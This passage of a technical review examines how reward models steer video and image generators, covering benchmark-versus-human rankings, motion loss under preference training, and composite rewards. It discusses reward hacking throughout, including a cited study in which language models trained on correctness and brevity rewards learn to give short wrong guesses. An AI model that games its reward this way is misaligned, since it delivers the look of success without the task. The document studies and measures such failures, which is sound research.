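VBench-2.0 and the human raters rank the generators differently. The IsoVRM-VR generator scores highest on VBench-2.0, which is consistent with its reward model's accuracy on the VBench-2.0 pairs and on shuffled clips. The raters ranked the IsoVRM-Q2 generator first, although its reward model was the least accurate of the three on VideoGen-RewardBench, GenAI-Bench and MJ-Bench-Video. A developer using any of those benchmarks to choose a reward model would have rejected that one.

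The generator trained with VideoReward ranked last on both measures, so the altered pairs seem to have helped. It is less clear that they did so by improving the reward model's perception. Two of the eight interventions use Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator being trained, as the weaker generator. The IsoVRM models were therefore trained on about 40,000 pairs in which its video was the losing one, usually against a video from the much larger model in the same family. VideoReward is older than Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and was not trained on its output. Training on this generator's particular faults could have made the IsoVRM models' scores more useful, regardless of what the models learned about frame order.

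The higher accuracy on VBench-2.0's pairs is also ambiguous. IsoVRM-VR's scores imply that Kling wins 81.2% of its comparisons and CogVideo 9.7%, while people preferred them in 64.6% and 28.1%. The reward model separates the generators more sharply than people do, which can raise its accuracy even if it judges individual videos no better. When Li and colleagues removed the pairs with a substituted generator from IsoVRM-Q2's training, its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the other three benchmarks. They don't report the change on VBench-2.0, where accuracy had improved.

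### How much weight the comparison can bear

The raters judged the same 240 pairs of videos in three separate passes, and their answers often differed between passes. Two passes gave the same answer 59.4% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. But the raters weren't guessing, because their choices within a pass almost always formed a consistent ranking of the three videos for a prompt. Across all three passes there were 5 contradictions, where random choices would produce about 60.

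Raters preferred IsoVRM-Q2's generator to VideoReward's in 56.2% of 240 decisions, and IsoVRM-VR's to VideoReward's in 57.1% of another 240. The standard error of each result would be about 3 points if every decision were independent, and it is larger because the 80 prompts were reused. Neither result is conclusive alone, but VideoReward's generator lost 272 of the 480 decisions in total, which is better evidence that it was the worst of the three. The order of the other two is much less certain, because IsoVRM-Q2's generator won only 54.6% of their direct comparisons. Raters never compared the tuned generators with the untuned one, so the study can't show that people preferred the videos after any of this training.

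The VBench-2.0 totals depend heavily on a few of the 18 dimensions. The table shows some of the dimensions that changed most and those most directly related to motion.

| VBench-2.0 dimension | Untuned | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view consistency | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Diversity | 47.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Dynamic spatial relationship | 27.5 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
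| Motion-order understanding | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Motion rationality | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |

Li and colleagues write that IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward reverses when multi-view consistency (whether a scene keeps its structure from different viewpoints) is left out, but in their published scores the lead only shrinks, from 2.6 points to 0.6. It reverses only when diversity is left out as well. IsoVRM-Q2's smaller lead does reverse without multi-view consistency alone, from 0.9 points ahead to 1.3 behind. Resampling the dimensions gives a range of −1.9 to +7.8 points for IsoVRM-VR's lead, so the totals don't establish which generator is better.

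Motion-order understanding, which measures whether actions happen in the order the prompt asks for, is the result that fits worst with the idea that better perception carries over to the generator. IsoVRM-VR detects shuffled segments 89.5% of the time, yet the score of the generator trained on it fell from 19.9 to 13.8, the lowest of the four. The drop amounts to about 11 of the 181 videos and could be partly chance. But the score shows no sign of the improvement we would expect if sensitivity to frame order taught a generator to order events.

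A likely reason is that the two tasks have little in common. Shuffling leaves abrupt jumps in a clip, and a reward model can learn to penalise those jumps without learning anything about the events shown. The generator doesn't produce such jumps, so all eight videos in a group would escape the penalty. If the IsoVRM models also kept VideoReward's design, which computes the motion score without the prompt, the part trained on shuffled clips could not check whether events followed the order the prompt requested.

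### A reversal with a different reward model

Tang and colleagues report another case in which the reward model with lower benchmark accuracy trained the better generator. Their model, RewardVerse, writes a list of weighted criteria for the prompt and then scores the video on each. On the visual-quality part of VideoGen-RewardBench, it chose the preferred video in 66.0% of untied pairs, compared with 75.6% for VideoReward.

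They then tuned Wan2.2-A14B with GRPO on each model's visual-quality score, with the same settings.

| VBench measure | Untuned | VideoReward | RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Average of six quality dimensions | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Average of three text dimensions | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

Both rewards improved imaging quality, the dimension closest to the training target. The generator trained with VideoReward got worse at matching the prompt, while the one trained with RewardVerse got slightly better, even though RewardVerse was the less accurate reward model on this benchmark. The decline fits the definition of reward hacking only loosely, because neither reward was meant to score prompt matching.

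The accuracy ranking is reversed on EvalVerse, a benchmark with human ratings of single videos. Tang and colleagues found that RewardVerse's scores had a correlation of 0.661 with the visual quality ratings, compared with 0.462 for VideoReward. If EvalVerse is the better test, the more accurate reward model did train the better generator. VideoReward's developers also built VideoGen-RewardBench, which favours their model. The experiment was small, with clips of only 17 frames and no human judges.

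### Are weak reward models hacked more?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that in image generation, weak reward models, which predict human preferences poorly, are more prone to hacking because they offer more superficial features to exploit, and that strong ones keep training stable. The paper states this formally as an assumption and does not prove it.

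The researchers tested four reward models on two sets of human preferences. CLIP picked the image people preferred in 60.3% of pairs, HPS in 72.9%, ICT in 87.6% and HP in 88.5%. ICT scores how fully an image conveys its prompt, and HP scores human preference. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on all four rewards at once, passing gradients through the last two denoising steps. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared the generated images with examples of how each reward typically fails. If it detected a failure, the researchers dropped the reward it identified as the cause and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

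GPT-4o identified HPS as the cause of oversaturated colours and vertical stripes at step 200, and CLIP as the cause of pixelated textures at step 600. Training on ICT and HP then continued to step 800 without a visible breakdown. Both weak rewards therefore failed before either strong one, as the hypothesis predicts. However, HPS failed 400 steps before CLIP despite being considerably more accurate, which is the opposite of the predicted order.

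It is also uncertain whether HPS caused the first breakdown. Ba and colleagues followed one prompt from step 100 to step 500, and experts dated the HPS failure to step 200. As the images deteriorated over that period, the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 and the CLIP score from 0.288 to 0.159, while the two strong rewards rose, ICT from 0.784 to 0.866 and HP slightly. A generator exploiting HPS should have raised the HPS score.

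Strong rewards can fail when used alone. The researchers had examples of breakdown from all four rewards, with ICT's the mildest, and they report that every generator trained on a single reward deteriorated quickly. The accuracy figures may also overstate the strong pair's accuracy, because ICT, HP and one of the two test sets come from an earlier paper by the same first author.

Indirect evidence from human annotators supports the hypothesis more. They compared the researchers' final generator with several others, using each one's best checkpoint. They preferred it to the untuned generator in 76.3% of comparisons, to the one tuned only on HPS in 74.2%, and to the one tuned only on HP in 61.3%. Of these three, the HP generator therefore came closest to the final one, while tuning on HPS apparently brought almost no improvement. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 93, so the study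 may have fewer usable comparisons than its 300 prompts suggest.

### Do larger reward models resist hacking?

One way to make a reward model stronger is to make it bigger. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and used them to tune image and video generators. Each reward model takes a new image and a reference image as input, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The reference was one of the best of several images that the generator had made before this tuning.

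They report that larger reward models judged images better and trained better generators, which supports the view that accuracy helps. They also claim that large reward models resist hacking, because the rewards these models gave still varied widely late in training. The rewards from small models converged, which they interpret as a sign that the generator was producing uniform, high-scoring outputs.

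Variation in the reward is a poor test of hacking. If a generator improves until nearly every image beats its reference, the probability of "yes" approaches 1 for all of them and the variation disappears, although the improvement is real. Two reward models can also give different spreads to the same images. If one scores four images at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and another scores them at 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the second shows 16 times the variance, although the images are the same. *RewardDance* is open to this objection when it compares two 2-billion-parameter models and finds more variation with the "yes" version than with a conventional one that outputs a score directly.

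Larger reward models don't always have better perception either. On IsoVRBench, VideoReward, with 2 billion parameters, performed best on average, and LiFT, with 13 billion, performed worst. The two differ in much more than size, so this doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who compared models trained in the same way. But a developer can't assume that a larger reward model from another source will be safer.

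### An experiment that could settle it

All these comparisons change several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train four reward models with the same architecture on different amounts of the same human preference data, so that accuracy varied while the design and the annotators' tastes stayed the same. The researchers would measure accuracy on new pairs of videos, both made from the same prompt by the generator they were about to tune. A reward model couldn't judge these pairs by recognising which generator made each video, and GRPO makes the same kind of comparison during training.

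They would then tune the generator on each reward model with several random seeds, continuing well past the best checkpoint. Diffusion-DRF's runs peaked at very different steps under different rewards, so a single stopping point can mislead. At regular intervals, people would compare the videos with the untuned generator's. The best checkpoint should improve steadily with reward model accuracy if perception is the main problem, but greater accuracy should mostly delay the decline if the main problem is optimisation. A bias shared by all the annotators would remain in every version, so testing for it would require a second set of reward models trained on different labels.

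It would also help to train two equally accurate reward models, one with the generator's own output in its training data and one without, to test the alternative explanation for the success of the IsoVRM models. Testing four reward models with three seeds each would be expensive, because it would take twelve runs, and Li and colleagues used 128 H200 GPUs for each of theirs. Starting with a generator of about 1 billion parameters, like the one in the *CoRe* experiments, would be more realistic.

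## Why does preference training take motion out of videos?

Loss of movement is the failure most particular to video, and it has appeared in very different kinds of training: DPO on human labels, a refitted latent reward with a fixed target score in *CoRe*, and an image reward applied to random frames in *Reward-Forcing*. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3, an image preference model, using the average score of the best 30% of each video's frames. Dynamic degree, a measure of movement, fell from 48.6 to 4.9, one of the largest such falls. VideoReward's motion quality score, which they didn't use in that run, rose from −0.34 to 0.47. Dynamic degree also fell when they trained on that score.

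### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is that annotators prefer slow, clean clips, so a generator trained on their labels learns to produce less motion. If this is the main cause, motion should fall only when training uses human preferences, directly or through a reward model trained on them. Motion should also stop falling when the two clips in each training pair move equally.

Another explanation is that reward models don't detect missing motion, so they would give a clip and a frozen copy of it about the same score. As with other blind spots, training should then reduce motion only if stillness raises the score in some other way.

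Motion may also fall because holding still is the easiest way to avoid visible errors. If so, it should fall under any reward that penalises errors and gives nothing for movement, even if no human ever labelled a video, and it should fall further as the reward rises. Fu and colleagues' results fit the second prediction. With three algorithms, they raised the HPSv3 score from 4.70 to 5.11, 7.23 and 8.10, and dynamic degree ended at 28.7, 14.2 and 4.9 respectively. The algorithms differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

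### Removing motion from edited videos

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* tests rewards on clips from which the researchers removed the motion. Editing suits this test because the source video shows how much movement the edited video should have. If the instruction is to change a walking person's coat, the person should keep walking.

The researchers took eight editing models' edits of 120 source videos from a benchmark called VE-Bench. They made three copies of each edit, all the same length as the edit itself. One copy shows every second frame for twice as long, one shows every fourth frame for four times as long, and one repeats the first frame throughout. They then checked which of the four versions each reward scored highest.

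Their composite reward, which combines agreement with the instruction, preservation of the source and temporal consistency, scored a copy highest in 97% of cases. Three of the four versions were copies, so random choice would pick one 75% of the time, and the higher rate shows that the reward favors less motion. VideoScore chose a copy in 80% of cases and VideoReward in 76%, about the rate expected from models that don't detect the difference.

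VideoReward's overall score appears neutral only because two strong, opposite biases nearly cancel. Its motion quality score was higher for a copy 98% of the time, while its text alignment score was higher for a copy 22% of the time.

The composite's preference came largely from its consistency term. Part of that term is a warping error, which measures how badly one frame matches the next after accounting for estimated motion. The error averaged 33.2 on the original edits, 23.4 and 16.1 on the two copies with held frames, and 0.03 on the frozen copies, where nothing changes between frames. Without the consistency term, the composite chose a copy in 62% of cases, which is below chance.

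To check whether people minded the missing motion, the researchers collected 500 votes from 25 raters on 100 comparisons, made from 30 source videos. Thirty comparisons paired the original with a copy with every second frame held, 30 with a copy with every fourth frame held, and 30 with a fake that used motion from another video. People chose the original in 96%, 98% and 100% of votes, respectively. The other ten comparisons were controls between two genuine edits, and people chose the first edit in 62% of votes, which is compatible with chance.

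The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward agreed with the majority of raters, leaving out ties.

| Reward | Every second frame held | Every fourth frame held | Borrowed motion | All tampered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 23 | 13 | 60 | 32 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 33 | 44 | 59 | 46 |
| VideoReward, overall | 53 | 47 | 63 | 53 |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 20 | 10 | 30 | 23 |
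| Motion-aware model | 90 | 93 | 77 | 87 |

VideoReward's motion quality score was right in about six of 30 comparisons on the mildest tampering and three of 30 on the stronger one. It may have done better on IsoVRBench's held frames because editing models often produce flicker, and holding frames hides some of it.

### What training did with the preference

The researchers then optimised against the composite in two ways. In latent optimisation, they adjusted the starting noise of a single video. They spent 40 steps matching its appearance to a reference edit, then 80 steps raising the composite with the appearance terms capped, so that only the consistency term could add to the reward. During those 80 steps the motion measure fell 55%, from 0.044 to 0.020, while agreement with the text rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Because the cap isolates the effect of the consistency term, an ordinary run might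 lose less motion.

The fine-tuning experiment passed gradients through the last denoising step to the weights of UniVideo, a video editing model. Motion fell by 28% across all clips and by 61% among clips whose initial edits contained real motion, while agreement with the text again improved. A repeat of the experiment used a second model, CogVideoX-2b, and eight source videos.

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Change in motion, UniVideo (clips with real motion) | Change in motion, CogVideoX-2b |
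|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore, temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware model | +1% | +9% |

The composite reward that removed motion from UniVideo's videos added some to CogVideoX's, so a reward's bias doesn't determine how training will affect a particular generator. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs also didn't noticeably reduce motion, probably because none of them was as still as the altered copies.

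The 61% figure may also rest on very few videos. The motion-aware model preserved motion better than the composite on every clip in that subset, and a one-sided sign test gave p = 0.016, which is what six wins out of six would give.

### A reward model that receives the motion

The motion-aware model is a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. Besides the source and edited videos, it receives the difference between each frame of the edit and the next:

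Δ_t = tanh(x_(t+1) − x_t)

Here x_t is frame t, and tanh keeps large differences from dominating. In a clip where every second frame repeats the one before it, every other difference is zero, so the model no longer has to infer the missing motion from features that barely reflect it.

The researchers trained the reward model with Bradley-Terry losses to score original edits above copies with held or frozen frames. The model could rank those pairs correctly by favouring any movement, so they added fakes in which each frame is shifted and rotated at random. Another loss term kept its scores correlated with those of the base reward model, which had learned from human ratings.

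Removing any one of three components made the model worse. Without the frame differences, it preferred the original in only 47% of cases, down from 100%, when the alternative was a copy with every second frame held. Without the random fakes, it rejected jittering clips 53% of the time, down from 100%. Without the link to the base model, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

The complete model never gave a copy the highest score on VE-Bench. It had trained on alterations of the same kind, but it also scored the original higher in 91% to 100% of pairs with three forms of motion loss it had not trained on. Its correlation with human ratings was barely above the composite's 0.55, so it detects lost motion far better than the composite but isn't clearly better at rating overall quality.

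During fine-tuning, the reward model kept motion close to its initial level in both video models. That supports the idea that better perception helps, but the training pairs also taught the reward model to penalise lost motion, which detecting stillness alone would not make it do. The raters judged only the altered clips, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the fine-tuned models' videos.

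### Losing motion without human labels

If annotators' taste were the only cause, a reward based only on geometry should not affect motion. *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, using the model to generate videos from an image and a prompt.

The reward checks whether a video could show one solid scene. A geometry model estimates a 3D point for every pixel in 25 frames and the camera's position. The method merges these points into a single cloud, projects the cloud back into each frame, and measures the average squared difference from the original pixels. If a wall bends as the camera passes, the cloud can't reproduce every view of it, and the error rises.

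A walking dog also raises the error, even if it walks perfectly. The cloud contains the dog at every position it occupied, so each reprojected frame shows a trail of dogs where the original frame shows a single dog. A dog that stands still leaves no trail, so the generator can lower the error by freezing the dog.

To avoid this, He and colleagues track the moving subject and leave it out of the calculation. But a fixed camera still makes the test easy, because the cloud only has to reproduce one view and the scene needs no consistent shape from other angles. They therefore add a camera reward, which penalises a clip when the average shift and rotation between neighbouring frames fall below a threshold but does not reward extra movement above it.

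For a third reward, a vision-language model answers yes/no questions about whether the subject moves as intended, moves plausibly, and keeps its shape and texture. The table shows how adding the rewards one at a time changes the results on 100 test clips. The last column measures geometric violations in the background with a method the rewards don't use.

| Training reward | Dynamic degree | Subject moves as intended | Geometric error |
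|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.463 |
| Whole-scene reprojection | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.298 |
| + camera reward | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.324 |
| + questions about the subject | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.338 |
| Reprojection without the subject | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.289 |
| + camera reward | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.317 |
| + questions about the subject | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.321 |

Reprojection without the subject lowered dynamic degree from 0.63 to 0.42, and adding the camera reward raised it to 0.70. The geometric error rose only from 0.289 to 0.317, still far below the untuned generator's. He and colleagues trained each version once, so small differences mean little, but a fall of 21 clips in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance.

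Videos also lose motion under DPO. Epipolar-DPO, which picks the winner of each pair by geometric error, cut dynamic degree from 0.63 to 0.31 on this generator and from 0.62 to 0.33 on one with 14 billion parameters. VideoGPA, another method in the comparison, discards candidates with too little camera movement before it forms pairs, and dynamic degree fell less, to 0.54 and 0.42. Neither criterion depends on human preferences, so the loss can occur without human labels.

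### Changing the pairs or the examples

*McSc* tries to correct the bias inside DPO. Its reward model, which learned from about 121,000 annotated videos, gave higher visual scores to videos with less motion. The method therefore weights the two halves of the DPO loss by how much each video moves:

w_w = 0.5 + sigmoid(m_w − m_l), and w_l = 2 − w_w

L = −log sigmoid( −β · (w_w · Δ_w − w_l · Δ_l) )

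Here m_w and m_l are the winner's and the loser's combined scores for object and camera motion, and Δ is the usual DPO error term. If both videos have the same motion score, both weights are 1 and this is ordinary DPO. If the winner's motion score is 2 points lower than the loser's, the winner's weight drops to 0.62, so it has less influence on the generator's training.

But the loser's weight then rises to 1.38, which pushes the generator harder away from the livelier video. The two weights always add up to 2, so the formula shifts emphasis between the videos without reducing the pair's total weight. It should protect motion only if the pull towards winners affects movement more than the push away from losers.

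The results on VideoCrafter2 suggest that it does protect motion.

| Training | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 42.50 | 80.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.06 | 78.47 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 81.93 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 83.15 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 82.81 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO used preferences from a different scorer, so the gap of more than ten points reflects a change in labels as well as in weighting. The table has no run that uses McSc's own pairs with ordinary DPO, which would separate the two effects. Using both kinds of motion did work better than using either alone, which is some evidence for the weighting.

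Fu and colleagues left the reward unchanged and added examples. In one prompt group out of six, they replaced four of the eight generated videos with clips mostly from stronger generators, or about one training video in twelve. Dynamic degree ended at 44.4, compared with 4.9 without the added clips, and the HPSv3 score ended at 7.32, compared with 8.10. With two clips per group instead of four, dynamic degree reached only 31.4. They had chosen many of the clips for high HPSv3 scores, not for movement, so simply including videos that move normally seems to have helped.

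### Weighing the explanations

Annotators' preference for slow clips can take motion out of videos even without a reward model. This happened in the DenseDPO experiments when ordinary DPO was trained on human labels. Motion can also disappear without such labels, as it did with WorldAlign's geometric reward and the editing study's composite reward.

People may prefer the stiller clips mostly because they have fewer errors, since Wu and colleagues found more errors in the livelier ones. When the moving clip doesn't have more errors, people seem to choose it. Raters in the editing study nearly always preferred the original to its held copies, although they may have disliked the stutter more than the lack of movement. In He and colleagues' study of 20 scenes on the larger generator, people preferred WorldAlign's videos to Epipolar-DPO's in 80% of judgements, and WorldAlign's dynamic degree was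 more than twice as high.

HPSv3 scores single frames, so it can't measure whether a video moves. That explains why it doesn't penalize a loss of motion, but not why training on it removed nearly all the movement. Something about still videos must have raised the frame scores, such as less blur or fewer deformed bodies.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clean clip scores 0.80, a visible error lowers the score by 0.50, and errors appear in 30% of lively clips but only 5% of nearly still ones. Lively clips then average 0.65 and nearly still ones average 0.775. The generator can raise its average score by 0.125 by reducing motion, even though the reward doesn't measure motion. If a better generator made errors in only 15% of its lively clips, the gain would shrink to 0.05.

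The explanation that less motion means fewer errors therefore covers the widest range of cases, provided that "errors" include correct movement that a reward scores as a fault. Whole-scene reprojection penalises the movement of a walking dog, and a consistency score penalises differences between frames. These rewards would penalise correct movement from a better generator too, which may be why Epipolar-DPO removed about as much motion from the large generator as from the small one.

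A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single explanation. Preference training removes movement when movement lowers the reward score and does nothing to raise it. Movement can lower the score because the reward model detects errors in moving clips, whether or not the errors are real, or because the model was trained on labels that favor slow clips. Reward models also detect motion poorly, so no reward for motion offsets the penalty. The composite's opposite effects on UniVideo and CogVideoX remain unexplained.

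### Why a higher dynamic degree is not enough

Rewarding dynamic degree, or choosing the checkpoint where it is highest, would not necessarily restore the subject's motion, because dynamic degree measures only the amount of movement. In WorldAlign's experiments, whole-scene reprojection with the camera reward brought dynamic degree back to 0.64, almost exactly the untuned generator's level, but the movement came from the camera passing a frozen subject. The subject moved as intended in only 22% of those clips, against 63% before training.

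Deformation can also raise dynamic degree. When Fu and colleagues added their outside clips to a different training algorithm, dynamic degree reached 58.3, compared with 48.6 for the untuned model. They warn that deformed bodies may have inflated this figure, and bodies do deform in one of their sample videos, which shows a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball. Other rewards for motion have produced flicker and camera shake.

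On VE-Bench, human ratings of edited videos had almost no correlation with the amount of movement (−0.09), but a correlation of 0.40 with how closely the movement matched the source video. A text-to-video generator has no source video, so a comparable check has to measure whether the movement fits the prompt, as WorldAlign does with its questions about the subject.

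## Does combining several rewards prevent hacking?

In WorldAlign, adding rewards for camera and subject movement restored much of the motion that the geometric reward alone had removed. Combining rewards is a common defence against hacking, but its limits depend on which explanation of hacking is right. If hacking comes from poor perception, a second reward should help as long as it detects faults that the first one misses. If it comes from the human labels, two reward models trained on similar choices will have the same preferences. If every fixed reward eventually fails, a sum of fixed rewards should also fail, but later.

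### What a second reward can catch

Adding a second reward helps when exploiting the first lowers the second. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, and ICT, which also measures how well an image conveys its prompt, rose by 6.2%. The two preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Adding HPS or HP to the reward would therefore have penalized the change in the images, while adding ICT would have encouraged it.

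In video, *VGGRPO* (2026) reports that a motion reward steadied the camera but left the scene geometry distorted. Adding a reward for geometric consistency reduced the distortion, and camera motion stayed smooth.

Combining several rewards helps, but the benefit is limited. Suppose the prompt asks for three apples on a plate, and training uses both a preference reward and an object detector.

| Image | Preference | Detector | Average | Average with preference counted twice |
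|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Garish colours, one apple missing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Three large apples, plate melting into the table | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the correct image scores higher than the garish one, because the missing apple lowers the garish image's average more than the bright colours raise it. If the preference score counts twice, the order reverses. Using the lower of the two scores instead of their average would stop bright colours from making up for a missing apple.

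None of these rules helps with the melting plate. Neither reward penalises the defect, and the image containing it scores slightly higher than the correct image on both rewards for other reasons, so no positive weights can rank it below the correct one.

### Steadier training, the same broken objects

Hong and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training was steadier than with HPS alone, but the images were still oversaturated and still contained broken objects. They also tested T2I-R1, an existing recipe whose rewards include HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

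The table gives GPT-4o's scores for realism and aesthetic quality on WISE, and the smaller model's faithfulness to reality on EvalAlign. The last three rows add ArtifactReward, the reward Hong and colleagues built to detect broken objects.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.764 |
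| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.757 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 | 0.784 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 | 0.5925 | 0.6730 | 0.769 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.930 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 | 0.876 |
| T2I-R1 + ArtifactReward | 0.5580 | 0.5195 | 0.6450 | 0.6000 | 0.902 |

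Combining the two rewards helped more than is apparent from the sample images. Each reward alone had made the larger model's images less realistic, but together they raised realism above the untuned model's level. Consistency with the prompt also rose, from 0.434 to 0.478, although HPS alone had lowered it. In this case, each reward seems to have limited the other's harmful effects.

Faithfulness hardly changed, even with T2I-R1's larger set of rewards. HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM all did poorly on the 202 pairs of clean and broken objects, so their sum gave the generator little reward for fixing broken objects.

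*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a similar partial success from adding HPS to a GenEval reward. Training on GenEval alone had stripped the backgrounds from images, and adding HPS brought back richer scenes while keeping the requested objects. The paper says this made hacking milder and delayed it but did not eliminate it, and it still recommends stopping training early.

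Some of that delay may reflect slower optimisation. After 300 iterations of GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score was 0.962 when GenEval was the only reward and 0.771 when training also used HPS and CLIP. It would be fairer to compare images with the same GenEval score. When the paper tested KL penalties, it did compare runs at similar rewards, and runs with and without a penalty showed similar hacking.

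### Adding a reward for the missing fault

If all the rewards miss a fault, the obvious remedy is to add one that detects it. ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues changed only the wording of the question and kept the model's weights fixed. They used about 200 labelled images, some clean and some flawed. In each round, a language model analyses the mistakes made with the current question and proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps the wordings that best predict the labels. The final question lists problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

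On the 202 test pairs, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161, tied in 2 and was wrong in 39, for an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing reward, ImageReward, reached 0.68. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the images used to choose the wording were separate from the test pairs, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller model's realism score from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and also improved its faithfulness. The aesthetic score fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour, but it kept most of its gain over the untuned model's 0.3790.

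This is good evidence for the perception view, because adding a reward that detected the fault worked where combining existing rewards had not. But models did all the judging on these benchmarks, and no human raters compared the tuned generators. ArtifactReward is also a fixed model that misjudged about a fifth of the test pairs, so a generator trained for longer might end up producing faults that ArtifactReward misses.

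### When one gain pays for another loss

Most composite rewards for video add their scores with fixed weights, and giving one score more weight can make the videos worse in other ways. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), which combines four rewards, reports that emphasising text alignment can make videos look less natural, while emphasising motion or aesthetics can produce pleasant videos that match the prompt less well. The framework's developers tuned the weights to find a compromise.

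*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports that if training rewards motion too early or too strongly, the generator may produce flicker and camera shake, which raise the motion score but damage the picture. The paper also reports a trade-off in a run of DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO, with three rewards and fixed weights. VideoReward's text alignment score rose from −1.91 to −1.17 and its motion score from 0.291 to 0.302, while its visual quality score fell from 3.45 to 3.41.

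A generator trained on two equally weighted rewards may neglect one goal because the other reward is easier to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models. In one example, a model earns one point for answering a maths problem correctly and another for keeping its response short.

Suppose a bare guess is always short and never right, while a worked answer is always long and right 90% of the time. The guess earns 1 point for brevity, and the worked answer earns an average of 0.9 for correctness. The researchers prove that in a simple model of this kind, an idealised form of GRPO always ends up guessing, even if it starts by mostly giving worked answers. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit even when only one is earned.

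In their experiments, lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts under this rule, compared with 22% when the rewards were added together. Its responses under the rule were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

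A video generator could favour stillness as a language model favours brevity, because a nearly still clip reliably earns a high consistency score and good movement is difficult to produce. The comparison is limited because a program can check a maths answer, but no video reward is reliable enough to serve as the condition for counting the others.

### Reward saturation and changing weights

Li, Liang and colleagues propose changing the reward weights during training. They want to prevent both shortcuts and reward saturation, in which the scores within a group become so close that GRPO mostly amplifies noise. With VideoReward and fixed weights, the reward levelled off, then repeatedly fell and recovered.

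Their method, TaRoS, sets new weights for every group of 16 videos. It first calculates each reward's mean score and how unevenly the scores are spread:

S = (√G − sum of scores / √(sum of squared scores)) / (√G − 1)

G is the number of videos. S is 0 if all the scores are equal and 1 if only one video scores above zero. The rewards have a fixed order, with visual quality first, and reward j gets the utility

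g_j = h(mean_j − τ_j) + β · (S_j − S_(j+1))

Here h is a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid, τ_j is a threshold based on earlier scores, and β sets how much the spread matters. The last reward has no successor, so its S stands alone. The weights are then

w_j = e^(g_j) / (e^(g_1) + … + e^(g_K))

where K is the number of rewards. TaRoS adds the weighted scores and standardises the totals within the group, as ordinary GRPO does.

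This formula may not suppress saturated rewards. In an invented example, every video in a group scores 0.90 for visual quality, while the text scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. S is 0 for visual quality and about 0.04 for text. With both thresholds at 0.75, β at 0.3 and an ordinary sigmoid, visual quality gets 51% of the weight and text 49%. The saturated reward gets slightly more weight because its mean is above the threshold. This does no harm if the visual scores are exactly equal, since subtracting the group mean reduces them to zero, but any noise in them would still get about half the weight.

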